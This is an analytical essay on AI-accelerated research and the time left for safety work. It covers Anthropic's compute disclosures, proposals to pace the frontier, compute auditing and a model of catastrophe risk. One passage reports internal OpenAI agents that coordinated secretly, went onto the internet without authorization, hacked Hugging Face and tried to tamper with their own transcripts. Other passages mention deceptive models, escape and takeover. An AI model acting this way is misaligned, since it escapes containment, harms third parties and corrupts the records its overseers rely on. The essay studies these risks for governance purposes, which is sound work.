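The length of training runs may limit how short the window can get. Chan and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more. If each new generation of models brings a year's worth of today's progress and takes at least three months, c can't exceed 4, and a three-year window lasts at least nine months. Developers could avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by using better methods to shorten training runs. In a version of their model where some software progress goes into shortening training runs,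 Davidson and Houlden still found that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the effect of a minimum time per generation. Progress can accelerate while generations get shorter. Once they reach the minimum, growth becomes an ordinary exponential if each generation still improves AI by the same factor, and it slows later as AI approaches the limit of what is possible. Ord thinks such a minimum is particularly likely. It would also help safety researchers by giving them a predictable amount of time with each generation before the next arrived.

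MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that running a model of fixed ability was becoming ten times cheaper each year, while the compute available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. AI research effort was therefore growing at least 25-fold per year, compared with about 4% for the number of human researchers. Over the following decade, they project growth of at least 12-fold per year without a software feedback loop and at least 50-fold with one. After AI research effort matches human effort, it grows 5-fold per year in their conservative scenario and 25-fold in their aggressive one.

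Their figures are for research effort, which grows much faster than progress. In their model of technology as a whole, a century's worth of progress in one decade requires about 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end. AI research effort would grow that much in about four years at 5-fold per year, or two years at 25-fold. The estimate partly double-counts cheaper chips, which contribute to both the fall in price and the growth in compute, but even half the estimated growth would be enormous. The projection doesn't show whether s would keep up with c, because it doesn't distinguish effort on safety from effort on capabilities.

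### Gradual and abrupt acceleration

A gradual acceleration gives people more time with useful AI assistants, but it can also bring dangerous models sooner. In the two invented cases that follow, the dangerous level is again three years away at today's pace. In the gradual case, models are useful throughout, and c is 1.5 for the first year's worth of progress, 3 for the second and 6 for the third. In the abrupt case, models are of little use for the first two years' worth of progress, so c stays at 1 until a much better model arrives and raises it to 10.

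| | Total time before dangerous models | Time with useful models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 14 months | 14 months |
| Abrupt | 25 months | 5 weeks |

If s equals c at every stage, both cases yield three years of safety progress. The gradual case is much better for work that depends on AI labor, because a two-month delay in setting up projects would use up all five weeks of the abrupt case. The abrupt case is better for work that people must do at their own pace, such as passing laws or developing a theory over years, because it leaves them eleven more months.

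The two courses can also follow one another. Davidson and Houlden point out that the same explosion can look as if it starts slowly and builds over several years, or as if it is already well under way, depending on how capable AI has to be to count as having automated research. They also simulated a gradual improvement from today's AI to full automation, and their main conclusion about the speed of progress still held. This is another reason gradual progress so far doesn't rule out a very fast final stage. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A safety team that waited for a single dramatic release would have missed most of that change.

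People disagree about which course leaves more usable time partly because they disagree about what weaker models can contribute. If Finnveden is right that mediocre copies can do valuable work, most of the 14 months in the gradual case are usable. Someone who thinks alignment needs a new theory, or judgment that weaker models lack, might count only the time taken by the last year's worth of progress. In the gradual case that is two months, which is not much better than five weeks.

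They also disagree about when models become dangerous. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. But a model with a narrow ability can cause serious trouble while it is still an unreliable researcher. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, roughly 1,200 of its internal agents were supposed to complete hacking tests separately. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Agents like these could speed up safety research considerably, but a company would need much stronger containment than OpenAI had before it could count the time spent with them as safe.

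## Who decides what the copies work on

The estimates of the window take the division of labor between safety and capabilities research as given. On another view, that division is the main decision. A copy that can debug a training run can also test a safety monitor, and both jobs can run on the same chips, so whoever controls the chips decides what the surplus labor works on. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", available for customers, internal use, or research and new models.

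### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, shows most clearly how one company divides its research compute. In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development. About 12% of research compute that week went to research led by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

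*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, instead describes the 12% as safety's share of the compute within AI-led research. That would be good news for the optimists, because safety's share of AI-led research would then be twice its share of Anthropic's research overall. The first reading is more likely, because EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Setting those two policies would require exactly the two figures as EconoTimes describes them.

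The 6% is a low estimate. IT之家 reports that Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute understates its share of effort. However, the figure covers a single week, and Anthropic measured it itself. It is close to Dean's guess of 3 to 5% for alignment.

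The 12% compute figure may leave out a great deal of AI labor. Anthropic grades its research tasks from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. "AI-led" corresponds to AL4, where AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. In August, AI led 26% of the work, and people and AI collaborated on most of the rest, for a total of more than 90%. If the compute figure uses the AL4 cutoff, it omits every agent that works closely with a person. Claude did much of the grading. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the level.

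Neither figure is a commitment. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate on slowing down, which suggests that competition helps keep the safety share at its current level.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made a much larger pledge, to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. It set up a team to do this, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving the 20%.

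OpenAI promised only a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, so even if it had kept the promise, that share would have shrunk as its total compute grew. If the total tripled every year, the promised amount would be about 2% of it after two years and 0.25% after four. Nobody outside the company could check how much of the promised compute was used.

A share of current spending doesn't shrink in this way. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%. However, budgets also include salaries, and "ethical use" covers more than Anthropic counted.

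### Proposals to slow down or redirect research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing to begin in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

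Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have learned much about alignment from that year's models. The models of 2026 can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these failures directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for slowing down in the sweet spot.

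Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has started working with evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

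The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a slowdown only if certain thresholds are crossed. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to spreading existing AI through the economy, or to research on safety and on society's defenses. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP hopes that people who disagree about how much AI can speed up research could still agree on a threshold, since those who doubt the acceleration would expect no company to reach it.

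It is hard to tell when a company has crossed a threshold. METR and Anthropic interpreted the evidence differently on whether Anthropic had passed its early warning threshold in the summer of 2026. If people with inside access to a company's data can't agree on this, a rule that depends on the answer could take effect months late, and a few months might be most of the time available to act during a labor surplus.

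OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on the models themselves. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the main measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Companies would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a company that relied on it alone could put its whole labor surplus into that stage without reaching the limit.

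Limits on training runs have a related weakness. If copies keep improving algorithms while a company waits for permission to train, the next approved run could use all the accumulated improvements at once and bring a sudden jump in capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a software overhang. It resembles the older idea of a compute overhang, but with unused algorithms instead of unused chips. Rivals could also steal the algorithms before the company uses them. Lifland therefore wants to limit the inputs to research, especially compute.

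### Logging and auditing compute

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, turned this idea into a detailed plan in November 2026. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a company do the following:

1. Log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and whether the output feeds into training. An entry for research also lists any agents that the job started.
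2. Convert the different chips into a common unit, and classify each job as capabilities work or something else, using a mix of AI and human judgment.
3. Publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something else.
4. Have an outside auditor verify the disclosure.

Once people can trust the figures, companies can agree to change them or regulators can require a change. The plan describes a fictional company before and after such a change.

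| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work, including the customer use that feeds into training, falls from 66% to 20% of compute, and most of the freed compute goes to customers. Research with little effect on capabilities, which includes safety research, rises from 6% to 37% of all research compute. The starting share equals Anthropic's figure for safety, and the final share is slightly more than the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

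Limiting research compute this way would slow software progress more as AI took over more of the research. If people do nearly all of it, the cut affects only their experiments, and Greenblatt's formula puts the new pace at (20 ÷ 66)^0.45, or 58% of the old one. If copies do all of it, the cut reduces both labor and experiments, and the pace falls to 30% of the old one.

Tadepalli gives another reason to expect such a limit to work. If growth in research compute caused much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, restricting that compute would remove more of the acceleration than METR's 80% figure for AI would imply.

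In the version of the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

### Gan's model of where safety compute should come from

Dean and Larsen take compute for safety from capabilities research. A company could also take it from serving customers, without slowing capabilities research. Gan compares these options in a model of one company and one regulator. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and delaying no level of capability by more than 12 months. The risk figures are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures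 Project, so the results describe a scenario based on those judgments.

At full speed, the company puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Capability F runs from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when AI outperforms the top human experts, and it grows according to

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

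Here K is total compute and x is the share that goes to capabilities research. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold during the takeoff, because better models do research faster. Gan sets its starting value so that the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Halving x cuts the pace at any given moment by about 29%, but the takeoff ends only about four months later because compute keeps growing.

The danger at any moment is

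hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the risk from each month spent with a model at capability level F, which might escape or cause harm at any time. k(F) is the risk from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slower progress means more months at each level, which adds to the monthly risk but doesn't change the risk from the steps. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. The total hazard over the takeoff is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the scenario, this probability is 75% at full speed, so H is about 1.39. Half of H comes from the monthly risk, and three quarters of H arises in the second half of the rise in capability.

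Safety knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 0.05)]

where s is the safety share. Half of the learning at the 5% share needs no compute of its own, since a company learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half rises with the safety share, but with diminishing returns. At 5%, the company learns enough in eight months to halve the hazard. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth. Gan chose the value 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which is also based on a judgment by the AI Futures Project.

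Taking extra safety compute from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new levels of capability. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each level. The company also spends longer at each level, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will no longer need at the end of the takeoff. How much customers lose by waiting depends on whether those chips could serve them. The filing that describes a single pool also warns that Anthropic might end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

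Gan calculates the effect of a small additional shift toward safety, starting from a split of 50% for capabilities research, about 15% for safety and 35% for customers. The units are specific to the model, so only the comparisons between columns are meaningful.

| | Taken from customers | Taken from capabilities research, if its chips can serve customers later | Taken from capabilities research, if they can't |
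|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard removed | 3.29 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Customer services lost | 39.3 | 66.1 | 37.1 |
| Hazard removed per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from capabilities research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers in either case. For the same reduction in hazard, taking compute from customers sacrifices less if they could use more than 63.5% of the compute after the takeoff. Below that share, taking some from capabilities research sacrifices less. In the table, customers end up with 95% of the compute if all the freed chips can serve them and 45% if none can.

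The answer also changes if capabilities research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, because a company can then cut it with less delay. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of this was safety research and other internal use, but even without safety's 6%, about 69% remains. A company like that would probably face less delay by taking compute from capabilities research, whatever happens to the chips later. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, at 66%, is also slightly above that threshold.

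### What the fall from 75% to 51% means

In the main scenario, Gan lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. This frees enough compute to raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8% if the share stays constant. If the company instead uses more of the safety compute early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. When the starting probability is 25%, using more of the safety compute early reduces it to 14%.

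In both cases, total hazard falls by about half, which is the more useful result because it holds whether or not one starts by thinking catastrophe is likely. It does depend on how quickly safety research reduces danger, a rate Gan derived by assuming that a year's pause would be very valuable. Someone who thinks alignment needs a new theory, or that copies would mostly produce convincing mistakes, has no reason to accept that rate. Gan finds that if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, slowing capabilities research would add more risk through longer exposure than it removed through extra learning. The main scenario also excludes any danger after the takeoff, on the assumption that an AI better than the top experts and still under control could help align its successors.

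### Why early safety compute is worth more

Safety knowledge reduces only the danger that comes after it, so the company gains more by acquiring it early. Suppose the company suddenly learned enough to halve the hazard. On the first day of the takeoff, this would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 50%. Halfway up the capability scale, when a quarter of the hazard has already passed, the same knowledge would reduce the probability only to 58%.

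Customers also lose less at the start when the company diverts a given share of compute from them, because it has fewer chips and its models are worse. In Gan's main scenario, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10% a month, as long as no other limit applies.

The case for spending early rests partly on Gan's assumption that learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety research, not the amount. Under that assumption, a company learns as much from 10% of a small fleet as from 10% of a fleet eight times as large. If more chips also mean more learning, the case is weaker.

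A labor surplus raises a bigger problem for the advice to spend early. In the main scenario, better models make capabilities research up to ten times as productive but don't make safety research any more productive. If they improved safety research too, waiting for better copies might be worthwhile. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than 3.16 times as productive over the takeoff before it could make sense for safety's share to rise relative to customers', and even that might not be enough. People who expect the surplus to do years of safety work in months are counting on a much larger gain. The advice is therefore safest for work that better copies can't speed up much, and for the preparations that Hobbhahn recommends.

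### Telling safety research from capabilities research

Every plan to redirect compute needs a rule for what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. Wrongly counting a harmless project wastes an opportunity, but missing one that speeds up AI defeats the purpose of the plan.

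Westover and Sheffield exempt narrowly defined safety work from the cap, so that companies can use their remaining compute on it. A cap that counted everything an AI company does would be simpler, and nobody could cheat by relabeling a project, but a company would gain nothing under it by choosing safety research over capabilities research. They also exempt outside access to models, because it spreads power and information beyond the company.

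A strict rule can also hinder safety research. A method that stops a model from cheating also makes the model more useful, so it would probably count as capabilities research and compete with training runs for space under the cap. Some of the fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found might count as well. Safety teams would have a reason to prefer work with no commercial value, such as detecting schemers or testing monitors. That would reduce spillover, but it could also displace some of the safety research that copies currently do best.

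A limit also gives a company a reason to classify its research in its own favor. Anthropic's 6% leaves out work with both kinds of benefit, which makes the company look less committed to safety than it might be. Under a cap, it would be tempted to count such work as safety research. Dean and Larsen say a determined company could get around their basic procedure. They worry most about mislabeled projects and about research run on computers missing from the company's records. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 20% cap might be using 26%. By Gan's square-root rule, its research would go about 14% faster than at 20%, but still much slower than at 66%.

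Compute is easier to trace than ideas. In Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. It is more useful for monitoring when copies do the research, because copies, unlike human researchers, can't think without using a company's chips. An auditor who can account for all the chips can therefore account for the total amount of AI labor.

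Public checks would be harder. Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of METR's October assessment, although METR could still disclose whether important findings depended on it. A compute audit might have less of this problem because its main results are a few percentages, though the descriptions of individual projects would be more sensitive.

### Rivals that don't follow

A company that cuts capabilities research could lose its lead to one that doesn't, and Gan's model includes rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay. In the model, the main policy avoids this problem by taking the extra safety compute from customers, so every level of capability still arrives on schedule. The company would lose revenue, and later it might be able to afford fewer chips. Gan sets this aside because companies buy most of their compute years in advance. That is reasonable for an 18-month takeoff but less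 so for a longer one.

If several companies slow down together, each needs to know that the others are doing so. Disclosures verified by an outsider, whether or not a law required them, would let a cautious company prove it was keeping to the agreement. The auditors would have to account for all of a company's compute, since the company could continue the forbidden research on hidden chips. Lifland notes that this applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally. The company could get around that rule by using a released model for the research, including one from another company. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination among competitors are legally difficult without government support.

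Companies in other countries might not join a slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to train on and less advanced algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work. If half of it did and American progress fell to a third of its former pace, Chinese progress would fall to about two thirds of its own, doubling its speed relative to American progress. China would still gain ground on the United States, but less than if its own progress hadn't slowed. Lifland and colleagues hope to extend domestic rules into an international agreement.

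### Compute that safety research can't use

A larger share for safety helps little if safety teams don't have enough good projects or if nobody can check the results. Gan's formula captures some of this through diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% almost triples the compute for safety but speeds up learning by only 36%. But the formula assumes that more compute always helps, and it doesn't account for copies that produce wrong results that reviewers accept.

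This objection is stronger against taking compute from customers than against slowing capabilities research. If safety research can't use the extra chips, customers give up service for nothing. But if a company moves chips from capabilities research to customers, its existing safety research has more time to catch up. Even if safety research gained nothing from its extra compute in Dean and Larsen's example, software progress would still fall to between 30% and 58% of its old pace, so the company would do 1.7 to 3.3 times as much safety research for each step of progress. Gan likewise finds that the more safety progress happens without its own compute, the stronger the case is for taking compute from capabilities research.
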